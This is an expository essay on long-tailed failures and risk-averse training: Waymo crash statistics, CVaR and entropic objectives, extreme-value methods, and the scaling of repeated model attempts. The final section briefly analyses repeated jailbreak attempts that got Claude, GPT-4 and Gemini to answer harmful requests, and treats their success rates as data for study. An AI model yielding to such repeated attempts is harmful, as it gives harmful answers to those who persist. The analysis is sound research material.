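Let qᵢ be the share of all failures that are of kind i. The chance that kind i appears exactly once among n failures is nqᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^(n−1). Adding this over all kinds and dividing by n gives Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^(n−1), the chance that a failure is of a kind absent from n − 1 earlier ones. With 1,000 failures, the difference between n − 1 and n hardly matters.

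We can use this to test Wentworth's conclusion. If 300 of the 1,000 failures were the only ones of their kind, fixing every recorded kind would prevent about 70% of future failures, so fixing problems as they appear would remove most of them. If 950 were the only ones of their kind, fixing every recorded kind would prevent only about 5%.

The result depends on how narrowly engineers classify failures. Categories as specific as "misjudged a cyclist carrying a ladder at dusk", rather than "hit a cyclist", would make almost every crash unique. For this purpose, two failures should count as the same kind if one repair would prevent both. The method also assumes that the recorded failures are independent draws from the conditions the system will face, so data from Phoenix may be of little use for predicting failures in snow. It estimates how many future failures will be of new kinds, but not how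 much harm they will do.

### Learning from a single example

Rare kinds of examples also matter during training. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman explains why an accurate model may have to memorise examples that look useless. A learning algorithm memorises an example's label if the trained model predicts that label but would be unlikely to if that example were removed from the training data.

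Feldman's model describes a population with many subgroups whose frequencies have a long tail. When a subgroup appears only once in the training data, the data don't show whether it is common enough to appear again or so rare that it almost never will. Fitting the example prevents errors if the subgroup is common enough to reappear, and does little harm if it isn't. Feldman proves that not fitting such examples raises the expected error above the best achievable level. The increase is at least the expected number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong, multiplied by the average frequency of a subgroup that has appeared once.

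The Good–Turing method can be used to estimate this loss of accuracy. If N₂ subgroups appear exactly twice in n training examples, the subgroups that appear once will together make up an estimated share 2N₂/n of future cases. Suppose that in 1,000 training examples, 300 subgroups appear once and 100 appear twice. The 300 subgroups will then account for about 20% of future cases, and a learner that gets all of those cases wrong loses about 20 percentage points of accuracy. If only five subgroups had appeared twice, the loss would be about one percentage point. Memorisation therefore helps when many subgroups are rare but still common enough to appear again.

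Experiments partly support the theory. In 2020, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing the most memorised images from training data reduced test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), presented as the first empirical test of the theory on language tasks, reported a similar result. It used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's predictions.

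Not every memorised example is useful, however. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, notes that models tend to memorise mislabelled examples as well as informative rare ones. High memorisation alone does not show which kind an example is, and only some memorised examples help with even one test case. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising wrong labels may reduce accuracy when there are many of them, and that it is unclear how far the theory's assumptions apply to typical datasets.

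Feldman's setting resembles Wentworth's second premise, in that one rare subgroup reveals little about another. But a single example can be enough to learn a subgroup, so learning cases one at a time still helps. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model which memorises rare features separately may then handle new combinations of them, in which case engineers do not need an example of every combination. This works less well when the combination itself causes the problem, as in Wentworth's example of six interacting subsystems.

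### Automated driving

Self-driving cars have long been the standard example of a long tail of situations, and published crash data now make it possible to compare the theory with experience. The simplest calculation concerns a failure that has never happened. If the chance of failure is p per mile, the chance of n miles without one is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about

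3/n.

The same rule applies to other tests. If all 3,000 of a language model's test responses are acceptable, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but the test can't rule out rarer failures. Some researchers therefore try to forecast them.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that an automated fleet was no worse would take 3/(1.09 × 10^(−8)), or about 275 million, miles without a death. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. No test fleet at the time could drive that far before its cars went on sale.

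Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the essential difficulty is the rarity and variety of dangerous events, rather than the shape of the tail. These events arise from a vast number of combinations of weather, roads and human behaviour. Most driving data therefore contain little information about them, and each improvement in safety leaves fewer to learn from. In some perception tasks, ordinary cases outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, but the usual methods for correcting such imbalances work only for ratios below about 1,000 to one.

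Liu and Feng have a theorem about the effect on training. Let B be the set of rare, critical events and P(B) their probability. Suppose the gradients from ordinary driving average zero, so that only events in B contribute to the true gradient. Setting the ordinary gradients to zero then leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If typical squared gradients are equally large inside and outside B, this also reduces the variance by a factor of at least 1/P(B). When P(B) is one in a million, the factor is at least a million.

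The assumptions are strong, and Liu and Feng expect them to hold only approximately, mainly early in training. Dropping the ordinary examples removes noise but adds no rare events, so a million examples would still contain only about one rare event. Engineers must also decide which events belong in B. Liu and Feng propose three partial remedies: gathering or generating more critical data, building models that generalise better, and preventing dangerous situations through defensive driving and roadside sensors.

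Their claim about shape holds for a single event of known probability. When there are many kinds of failure, the shape of the distribution still matters because it determines how quickly fixing them lowers the total.

Driverless fleets have since covered the distances that once seemed impractical. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers over the same distance, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. The reduction is 82% for crashes causing any reported injury.

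Three of the areas had no serious-injury crashes at all. The 3/n rule shows how much that establishes in each.

| Area | Driverless miles | Upper bound on serious crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes there than human drivers. In Austin, the upper bound is just below the benchmark, and it would be slightly above with a two-sided 95% interval, which uses 3.7 instead of 3. In Atlanta, cars that crashed at the human rate would have about a 15% chance of having no serious crashes over that distance.

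Deaths are harder to assess. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Its 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only if there are no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and was hit by another car. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, even if the automated car was not at fault. The human death rate is also based on a national mix of roads, which differs from city driving.

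Waymo's figures depend on its choice of benchmark. It adjusts human crash rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive. It also raises the benchmark for injury crashes to account for unreported ones, but does not do this for serious-injury crashes.

The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic reports that injury crashes were 81% less frequent, although the overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers.

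Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes critics with other concerns. Some argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car mostly shows the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says aggregate figures can make unusual cases seem less important. IIHS president David Harkey considers current data collection inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

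The collision types provide limited evidence about the remaining tail. Front-to-rear collisions, a familiar type, account for about half of the injury crashes in Waymo's data (88 of roughly 180). They were 48% below the benchmark, while injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below it. The front-to-rear crashes may not share a cause, since many different mistakes, including those of other drivers, can end in a rear-end collision. A Good–Turing estimate would require classifying the crashes by the repair that would have prevented them.

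Waymo now provides more than 500,000 paid trips a week, according to Infobae. This supports the threshold reply, because a service can become valuable in chosen areas without solving every corner case. The number of trips does not show that fixing problems after they occur was enough, since Waymo says it judges readiness through a broader safety case and treats the crash data as a retrospective check.

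Engineers can also correct some problems before they cause crashes. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction zones. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, federal data contained no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix.

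## Risk measures that weight the worst outcomes

One loss of 500 adds as much to an average as 500 losses of 1. Engineers may prefer a system that avoids the single large loss, even if its average loss is somewhat higher. They can train it to minimise a *risk measure*, a number that summarises a distribution of losses and can give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

Suppose model A loses 1 on every use. Model B loses 500 with probability 0.001 and nothing otherwise, and model C loses 100,000 with probability 0.000001 and nothing otherwise. Their average losses are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so training on the average would favour C over B and B over A.

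### Value at risk and CVaR

The *value at risk* (VaR) at level q is the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) is at least q, where L is the loss. At q = 0.99, it is 1 for Model A and 0 for Models B and C, because they lose nothing on more than 99% of uses. B's VaR would still be 0 if its rare loss were 500 million.

VaR can also penalise spreading risks. A loan that loses 100 with probability 0.8% has a VaR of 0 at the 99% level. Two independent loans of this kind have about a 1.6% chance of at least one loss, so the VaR of the pair is 100.

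*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 1 − q share of outcomes. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, write it as

CVaR_q(L) = (1/(1 − q)) ∫ VaR_s(L) ds, from q to 1.

Model B's worst 1% of uses consists of the 0.1% that lose 500 and another 0.9% that lose nothing, so its CVaR at the 99% level is 50. Model A's is 1, so A is the better model by CVaR even though B has the lower mean loss.

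Model C's CVaR is only 10, although its rare loss is 200 times as large as B's. When all of a model's losses fall within the worst 1% of uses, its CVaR at 99% is 100 times its mean, so CVaR ranks B and C in the same order as the mean does. C's CVaR reaches 100,000, the size of its rare loss, only at q = 0.999999.

In 2000, R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula that makes CVaR easier to minimise:

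CVaR_q(L) = min over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)]/(1 − q) }.

For a continuous loss, the slope of the expression with respect to c is 1 − P(L > c)/(1 − q). This is zero when the loss exceeds c with probability 1 − q, so the best c is the VaR. A training program can adjust c together with the model's parameters, without calculating the VaR separately.

### The entropic objective and tilted training

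The *entropic objective* is

(1/β) log E[exp(βL)], with β > 0.

It approaches the mean loss as β approaches 0 and the largest possible loss as β grows. When applied to rewards instead of losses, the same formula favours rare successes.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| VaR at 99% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at 99% | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| Entropic objective, β = 0.001 | 1 | 0.65 | 86,184 |
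| Entropic objective, β = 0.01 | 1 | 13.8 | 98,618 |

C is by far the worst model under the entropic objective at both settings. Whether A or B ranks higher depends on β, which has to suit the size of the losses that matter.

*Tilted empirical risk minimisation*, a name that Tian Li and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies this formula to the losses in a sample. Training then minimises

(1/β) log((1/n) Σ exp(βℓᵢ)),

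where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. In each gradient step, an example's weight is proportional to exp(βℓᵢ). With β = 1, an example with a loss of 5 has about 55 times the weight of an example with a loss of 1. A negative β does the opposite and reduces the influence of large losses, which can help when many of them come from wrong labels.

### What each measure guards against

CVaR and the entropic objective are both averages under pessimistic probabilities. *Distributionally robust optimisation* makes this idea explicit. Engineers choose a set of distributions that they consider possible, and train the model to minimise its average loss under the worst of them:

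min over models of max over Q in the set of E_Q[L].

CVaR at level q is the highest average loss under any distribution that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 1/(1 − q). At the 99% level, this limit is 100. For Model B, the worst such distribution raises the chance of losing 500 from 0.001 to 0.1, for an average loss of 50. Minimising CVaR at 99% therefore makes sense for someone who fears that rare losses might be up to 100 times more common than they seem.

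The entropic objective has no such limit. It equals

max over Q of { E_Q[L] − KL(Q‖P)/β },

where P is the original distribution and KL(Q‖P) is the KL divergence of Q from P. For Model C, raising the disaster's probability from one in a million to almost 1 gives a KL divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8. At β = 0.01 the penalty is about 1,382, which leaves 98,618 of the 100,000. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of an event's rarity, so a large enough loss outweighs almost any degree of rarity.

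The entropic objective is infinite when losses are heavy-tailed. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent a and a minimum of 1. Moving nearly all the probability to losses of x or more incurs a penalty of about a·log(x)/β and raises the average loss to at least x. Since x grows faster than log(x), the average loss minus the penalty can be made arbitrarily large. The same result follows from the definition of a heavy tail, under which E[exp(λL)] is infinite for every λ > 0. It therefore holds even for the log-normal distribution, whose mean and variance are finite.

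A sample always gives a finite value for the entropic objective, but that value depends mainly on the largest loss and keeps rising as the sample grows. With a = 1.5 and β = 0.1, the estimate would typically be around 370 for 10,000 draws and 9,900 for a million.

CVaR is finite whenever the mean is. For a Pareto distribution with tail exponent a > 1, it is a/(a − 1) times the VaR, which is three times the VaR at a = 1.5 and 11 times at a = 1.1. At a ≤ 1 both the mean and the CVaR are infinite, so CVaR cannot be used to distinguish two models with the same exponent, even if one of them causes large losses twice as often as the other.

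### A CVaR training step

With q = 0.99 and a batch of 1,000 examples, a basic CVaR training step works as follows:

1. Compute the model's loss on all 1,000 examples.
2. Find the 10 largest losses and set c at the boundary between them and the rest.
3. Average the gradients of those 10 losses.
4. Move the parameters a small step against that average gradient.

The other 990 examples help determine c but do not directly affect the update. This is the opposite of truncation, which removes or shrinks the largest losses. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the mislabelled examples may supply most of the gradient.

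An average of 10 gradients is about 10 times as noisy as an average of 1,000 gradients with the same spread, and gradients from extreme losses often vary more. Matching the precision of ordinary training therefore takes at least 100 times as much data per step. At q = 0.999, one example determines the whole step. The batch estimate also understates the true CVaR on average, because step 2 picks the c that minimises the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula on that batch's losses.

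Model C is harder to assess because there is about a 90% chance that its disaster never appears in 100,000 tests. Every loss in the sample is then zero, so the mean, the CVaR and the entropic objective are also zero for any q and β. Reweighting does not help, because it only changes the influence of examples already in the data. If the disaster appears once, the estimated CVaR at 99% is 100, or 10 times the true value.

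*Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) explains how many tests it takes to estimate a disaster's probability directly. If that probability is p, the standard deviation of a single test's result, divided by p, is √((1 − p)/p). This ratio is about 1,000 for Model C, so reducing the typical error to 10% of p takes about 100 million tests.

Some distributionally robust methods let the worst-case distribution alter examples as well as reweight them. These methods can cover unseen events that resemble examples in the data, but engineers must decide in advance which alterations to allow.

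### Group-robust training

When engineers know which kinds of case a model handles badly, they can use group-robust training, which divides the data into labelled groups and minimises the average loss of the group that is currently doing worst. This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation in which the set of possible distributions contains every mixture of the groups.

In 2019, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities. They trained an image classifier to decide whether each person had blond hair, and fewer than 1% of the training photographs showed blond men. With ordinary training, the classifier was about 95% accurate overall but only 41% accurate on blond men.

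Group-robust training made no difference by itself. The network was large enough to fit almost every training photograph, so no group had a high training loss to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues also used strong regularisation, which discourages such close fitting, accuracy on blond men rose to about 87%, compared with about 38% for ordinary training with strong regularisation. Overall accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

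This is good evidence that training can improve results on an uncommon group with only a small drop in average performance. But the training data contained more than 1,000 photographs of blond men, and someone had labelled the group. The method would not have helped with a kind of photograph that nobody had collected.

### Risk-averse fine-tuning of language models

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies a form of CVaR to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each round of training uses only the lowest-scoring share of a batch of responses.

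A model that learns only from failures may never learn to produce good responses, so Chaudhary and colleagues began with a model already fine-tuned on positive examples. They used every response in the early rounds, then gradually reduced the share they used.

One task was to continue a film review so that it sounded positive, however negative its opening. The main tests used GPT-2, a small language model, with three training runs per method. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score (higher is better) was −1.16 after ordinary fine-tuning and −0.44 after risk-averse fine-tuning. The scores varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 respectively. Risk-averse training also produced better scores on the worst prompts in two other tasks, where the model had to continue text without being toxic.

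Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of texts, worsened from 44.3 to 47.4. In a single run with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the sentiment score on the worst openings also improved, from −1.51 to −1.11, while perplexity again worsened, from 22.1 to 23.0.

This method selects the lowest scores across a whole batch, so it tends to concentrate on difficult prompts. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead define the objective separately for each prompt, as the average score of the worst responses to it. They also compared models trained with the earlier method at different risk levels. The table shows results for Pythia-70M, a very small model, with five runs per setting. Higher scores are better throughout.

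| Task | Training focus | Average of worst 20% | Average of worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful responses | worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| | worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Positive film reviews | worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| | worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic text | worst 10% | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| | worst 90% | −0.292 | −0.094 |

Focusing on the worst 10% of responses greatly improved the worst 20% in all three tasks. In two of the tasks, it also slightly improved the average of the worst 80%, the closest available figure to an ordinary average. This may be because most responses were already good and there was more to learn from the worst ones.

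In the film review task, the same focus apparently lowered the broader average from 0.89 to 0.79. The size of this drop is unreliable because the standard deviations were around 0.25 and the figures are inconsistent with each other. The scores are probabilities, so they cannot exceed 1. If the worst 20% of responses average 0.29, the worst 80% can average at most 0.82, which is below the reported 0.89.

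Liu and colleagues also trained one model that takes the desired risk level as an input. On the worst 20% in the harmful-response task, it scored 8.54, close to the 8.58 of a model trained only for that level. Users could therefore choose more caution for medical questions than for fiction without a second model.

Neither project tested protection against very rare failures. Their risk levels covered between 10% and 90% of responses, and a failure that occurs once in a million responses would almost never appear in a training batch. Both projects also relied mainly on automated scores, so a bad response that the scoring model rated highly would not count as a failure.

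### Extrapolating from moderately large losses

At q = 0.998, CVaR averages only the four largest of 2,000 simulated losses. To get more information from each sample, Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, use a larger number of moderately high losses to estimate the shape of the tail further out.

The basis is a theorem from extreme-value theory. For a wide class of distributions, the amount y by which a loss exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

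P(L − u > y | L > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. For a power law, ξ is 1/a. With u at the 90th percentile, 200 of the 2,000 losses help to estimate σ and ξ. If s is P(L > u)/(1 − q), the estimated CVaR is

u + (σ/(1 − ξ)) · (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ).

The formula requires ξ below 1, which is the familiar condition that the mean be finite.

Davar and colleagues first tested the method on simulated losses drawn from a generalised Pareto distribution, with tail exponents of 2.5, 1.67 and 1.25. Over 50 runs at each exponent, it approached the best policy faster than ordinary CVaR training, and its advantage grew as the tail became heavier. This was an ideal case, because the losses had exactly the tail shape that the method assumes.

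In the second test, a bank that had sold an option had to decide how much of one type of risk to offset by buying other options, so as to minimise CVaR at the 99.9% level. A brute-force search with a million simulated price paths per setting put the best proportion at about 60%. With only 1,000 paths per training step, ordinary CVaR training relies on a single loss. The extreme-value method made much smaller errors, although neither method converged to the best proportion. Its advantage was smaller with 10,000 paths.

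Davar and colleagues simulated returns from a distribution whose tails shrink exponentially. These returns are light-tailed in the sense defined earlier, although Davar and colleagues describe them as fat-tailed. The policy had only one adjustable parameter. Their way of computing gradients requires another set of simulations for every parameter, which is impractical for a neural network.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin removed that obstacle by differentiating the CVaR formula directly. They trained neural networks with four hidden layers to hedge an option whose price could jump, again at the 99.9% level. One network used ordinary CVaR and the other used the extreme-value estimate. On 100,000 ordinary market paths, both had an average error of −1.31, where a negative error is a gain. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1% of market outcomes, the average error was 17.49 with ordinary CVaR and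 10.03 with the extreme-value estimate.

These results are compatible because the extreme paths are rare. A difference of 7.5 on 0.1% of paths changes the overall average by less than 0.01. The size of the benefit is uncertain, however. In a separate comparison with four runs per method, the two methods ended with similar CVaR on held-out data, although the extreme-value method improved faster at first. Pérez Mendoza and Godin selected the extreme paths by the option's payoff, not by the size of the hedging error. They also did not train a network on the average loss, so the experiment does not measure the cost of risk aversion itself.

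The fitting method underestimates very heavy tails. It estimates ξ from the mean and variance of the losses above the threshold, and its formula always gives a value below 0.5, which corresponds to a tail exponent above 2. If the losses follow a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, the CVaR at 99.9% is 300. A fit with the threshold at the 90th percentile, the exact mean excess and ξ at its upper limit would give about 181.

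In robot control, engineers often maximise reward subject to a limit on the total cost of an episode, such as the number of time steps a robot spends in a forbidden area. Most methods apply the limit to the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed it often. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fits a generalised Pareto distribution to costs above the average and requires a high percentile of the cost to stay within the limit. This constraint is closer to a limit on VaR than on CVaR. The method, EVO, also replays episodes with unusually high costs or rewards more often during training.

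The experiments compared EVO with four other methods on eight simulated tasks, using six runs per method. In the navigation tasks, where the robots began training above the cost limit, EVO soon brought the average cost below the limit and kept it there. Its rewards were similar to those of CPO, a standard method that limits the average cost. In one task CPO earned higher rewards but exceeded the limit.

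EVO ranked first in seven of the eight tasks, and a close second in the other, when scored by average reward divided by the rate of violations. It took about half an hour longer to train than CPO, which took 11 and a half hours. Removing either the extreme-value limit or the extra replay made the results worse, so both contributed to the improvement.

The experiments contained no heavy-tailed harm. In the four speed-control tasks, each time step has a cost of 0 or 1 and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the total cost cannot exceed 1,000. The results are therefore evidence that EVO reduces how often a robot exceeds a budget, but they do not test it against an enormous loss. Gao and colleagues also set the threshold for fitting the tail at the average cost, although the theorem applies only to high thresholds.

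### Where to begin the search

Even with good estimates of rare losses, an optimiser may fail to find the best solution. Lam and Meesena study objectives of the form

f(x) + γp(x),

where x is the decision, f(x) is an average loss and p(x) measures extreme risk. For the two terms to matter equally, γ has to be roughly 1/p at the best solution, which could mean a weight of a million. Small changes in x can then change the objective enormously.

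The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula illustrates the difficulty. Suppose losses follow the standard normal distribution and 1 − q is one in 100,000, so the best c is about 4.26. At c = 0, half of all losses exceed c and the slope is about −50,000. A step size of 0.0001 therefore moves c past 4.26 to 5. The slope there is slightly below 1, so each further step moves c back by less than 0.0001, and returning to 4.26 takes thousands of steps. A step size 10 times smaller avoids the overshoot but makes progress near 4.26 extremely slow.

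Starting above the target avoids this problem. At c = 10 the slope is almost exactly 1, and a step size of 0.01 brings c close to the target in about 600 steps. Lam and Meesena call such a starting point a *safe start*, meaning one whose extreme risk is roughly no greater than the best solution's. In their simulations of this problem, 2,000 steps were enough from any safe start they tried, given a suitable step size. From below the target, no step size worked unless the starting point was already very close.

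The simulations also used *variance reduction*, techniques such as generating rare events more often than they really occur and then weighting them correspondingly less. Without it, even a safe start needed 10,000 times as many samples per step to be as stable.

Lam and Meesena prove that, with a safe start and efficient variance reduction, the number of samples needed grows more slowly than exponentially as the target event becomes rarer. They also construct problems in which an unsafe start makes the growth exponential under any non-increasing step-size schedule. The theory covers light-tailed, convex problems, so it does not directly apply to neural networks with heavy-tailed losses. It also assumes a simulator that can produce the relevant disasters, but a simulator may omit failures that nobody has imagined.

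A safe start for a robot might mean beginning with an overly cautious policy and gradually relaxing it. Chaudhary and colleagues instead began with ordinary training and increased risk aversion later. They worried that training would include too few good responses, whereas Lam and Meesena worry that one huge gradient will throw the optimiser off course.

### Risk aversion or a better loss function

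Liu et al. and Chaudhary et al. both justify risk-averse training by arguing that many good responses can offset a few very harmful ones in an average. A defender of expected utility would reply that this happens only when the harmful responses are assigned too small a loss. On this view, if a loss of 500 is more than 500 times as bad as a loss of 1, designers should replace the 500 with a larger number and then minimise the average.

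Squaring the losses is one way to do this. The average becomes 1 for Model A, 250 for B and 10,000 for C, so A is now the best model and C the worst. CVaR at 99% also puts A first, but it prefers C to B. A different loss may therefore suit designers who care most about the largest disasters better than CVaR does.

The entropic objective is compatible with expected-utility theory, because ranking models by (1/β) log E[exp(βL)] gives the same order as ranking them by E[exp(βL)], which is an ordinary average of a steeply rising function of the loss. CVaR, by contrast, can violate the theory's *independence axiom*, under which a preference between two options should not change when both are mixed in the same way with a third.

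Suppose there is a 2% chance of losing 1,000 whichever model is used, and the chosen model determines the loss otherwise. The worst 1% of outcomes are then all losses of 1,000, so CVaR at 99% is 1,000 for both A and B, although A's was much lower than B's before. If designers add even a small multiple of the mean to CVaR, they will switch to B.

The choice of model also depends on whether CVaR is applied to the loss from one use or to the total loss from many. Over a million independent uses, Model A loses exactly 1 million, while Model B loses about 500,000, with a standard deviation of about 16,000. The CVaR at 99% of B's total loss is about 542,000, so a company that cared about its total loss would choose B even if it were quite risk-averse, although it would choose A if it used the CVaR of a single use. The calculation for the total fails if the losses are not independent, for example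 because one software fault affects every copy on the same day.

Risk aversion has better justifications than the argument about offsetting. One is doubt about the probabilities. If designers think that a test may understate the frequency of rare failures by a factor of up to 100, CVaR at 99% gives the worst average loss consistent with that belief. Another is that the tail average can directly affect a company's costs. Davar and colleagues note that capital requirements in finance and insurance depend on average losses in the worst scenarios, and capital is expensive to hold.

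Changing the loss function to give large losses more weight also makes estimation harder. If a loss has tail exponent a, its square has exponent a/2. With a = 1.5, the original loss has a finite mean, but the squared loss has exponent 0.75 and an infinite mean. So a loss function that weights disasters as heavily as the designers intend can have a mean that no amount of data can estimate.

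## Objectives that reward the best attempt

An engineer looking for a faster program can try thousands of versions and keep only the fastest. If the failures waste only computing time, the average version's speed hardly matters. A training method used here should give extra weight to the best outcomes instead of the worst.

The blogger benkuhn argues in *Searching for outliers* (2022) that the value of jobs, ideas, companies and relationships is heavy-tailed, and that people therefore tend to stop searching too early. For example, of the 3,200 companies that the startup investor Y Combinator had funded by November 2021, five made up about 65% of the total value of $575 billion.

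### How the best of n draws grows

A longer search helps more when the highest of n independent draws rises faster with n. The table gives the average highest draw for three distributions.

| Distribution | One draw | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Growth for large n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0 | 2.5 | 3.9 | √(2 log n) |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 1 | 5.2 | 9.8 | log n |
| Pareto with a = 2 and minimum 1 | 2 | 18 | 177 | n^(1/a) |

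Going from 100 draws to 10,000 adds about 1.3 to the best draw from the normal distribution and 4.6 to the best from the exponential. It multiplies the best draw from the Pareto distribution by 10, or by about 46 if a = 1.2.

This supports benkuhn's advice when the quantity is heavy-tailed. But a long search can also be worthwhile with a light tail, if success means passing a high threshold. Suppose scores follow the standard normal distribution and only a score above 3.5 would beat the current record. The chance of a new record is about 2% with 100 draws and about 90% with 10,000, even though the average best score rises by only 1.3.

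### The dispute over human performance

One of benkuhn's examples is the effectiveness of knowledge workers, though psychologists disagree about whether human performance is heavy-tailed. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) challenged the common assumption in personnel research that performance is normally distributed. They collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, with performance measures such as publications, award nominations, votes and home runs.

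"The Best and the Rest" (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) fitted a normal distribution and a Pareto distribution to each of its samples of individual performance, and compared them using the chi-square statistic, which is larger when the fit is worse. The largest of its five studies counted the articles that 490,185 researchers had published in leading journals. The Pareto distribution fitted better in all 54 academic fields.

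This is good evidence against the normal distribution but weaker evidence for a power law. The data on researchers included only people with at least one article, so the distribution had a sharp lower edge that a normal distribution could not fit. An exponential or log-normal distribution might also have fitted better than the normal.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme skew may come from the way O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. They listed seven conditions a measure must meet before it can support conclusions about the distribution. According to Marritt, in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, they sampled only the upper tail of a normal distribution in their key demonstration.

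Suppose athletic ability is normally distributed and only people more than two standard deviations above the population average become professionals. About 6% of the professionals will be more than three standard deviations above that average, and 0.1% more than four. Most will be close to the entry standard and a few far above it, so the group is strongly skewed even though its tail is light.

Measurement can also hide skew. O'Boyle and Aguinis left out supervisors' ratings because employers often tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve.

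Both sides' evidence is about output, not the distribution of intelligence. Output also depends on opportunity, colleagues and reputation, and advantages can multiply. If output is the product of five skills, someone who is 20% better than a colleague at all five produces about 2.5 times as much. A product of many such factors is often roughly log-normal, and therefore heavy-tailed.

Comparing people does not show whether one person's achievements come from a few of their many attempts. In an anecdote from benkuhn, about 95% of roughly 150 early blog posts were forgettable. Researchers can study the question directly in a language model by having it attempt the same problem thousands of times.

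### Repeated attempts at the same problem

If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. With p = 1%, this chance is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

Across a whole benchmark, however, researchers had found that the failure rate often falls much more slowly, roughly as k^(−b) for some constant b. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference using two existing datasets. In one, the Pythia family of language models attempted 128 competition mathematics problems. In the other, attackers tried to "jailbreak" models including Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini into answering 159 harmful requests that they should refuse.

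On each problem or request, failure fell exponentially. The power law came from the differences between problems. Suppose the density of success rates near zero is Cp^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. The chance that k attempts at a randomly chosen problem all fail is then approximately

∫ (1 − p)^k · Cp^(b−1) dp, from 0 to 1.

For large k, only small values of p contribute much, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp gives

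Ck^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du, from 0 to infinity, = CΓ(b)k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, does not depend on k.

When b = 1, success rates are evenly spread near zero, and ten times as many attempts reduce failures to a tenth. When b is below 1, success rates are concentrated near zero. At b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only roughly halve the failures, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions failure can follow this power law only if the density of success rates has this form near zero.

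After k attempts, most of the unsolved problems have success rates below about 1/k. The number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is therefore heavy-tailed, with tail exponent b. If b is 1 or less, the mean number of attempts is infinite, even though a problem with success rate p needs only 1/p attempts on average.

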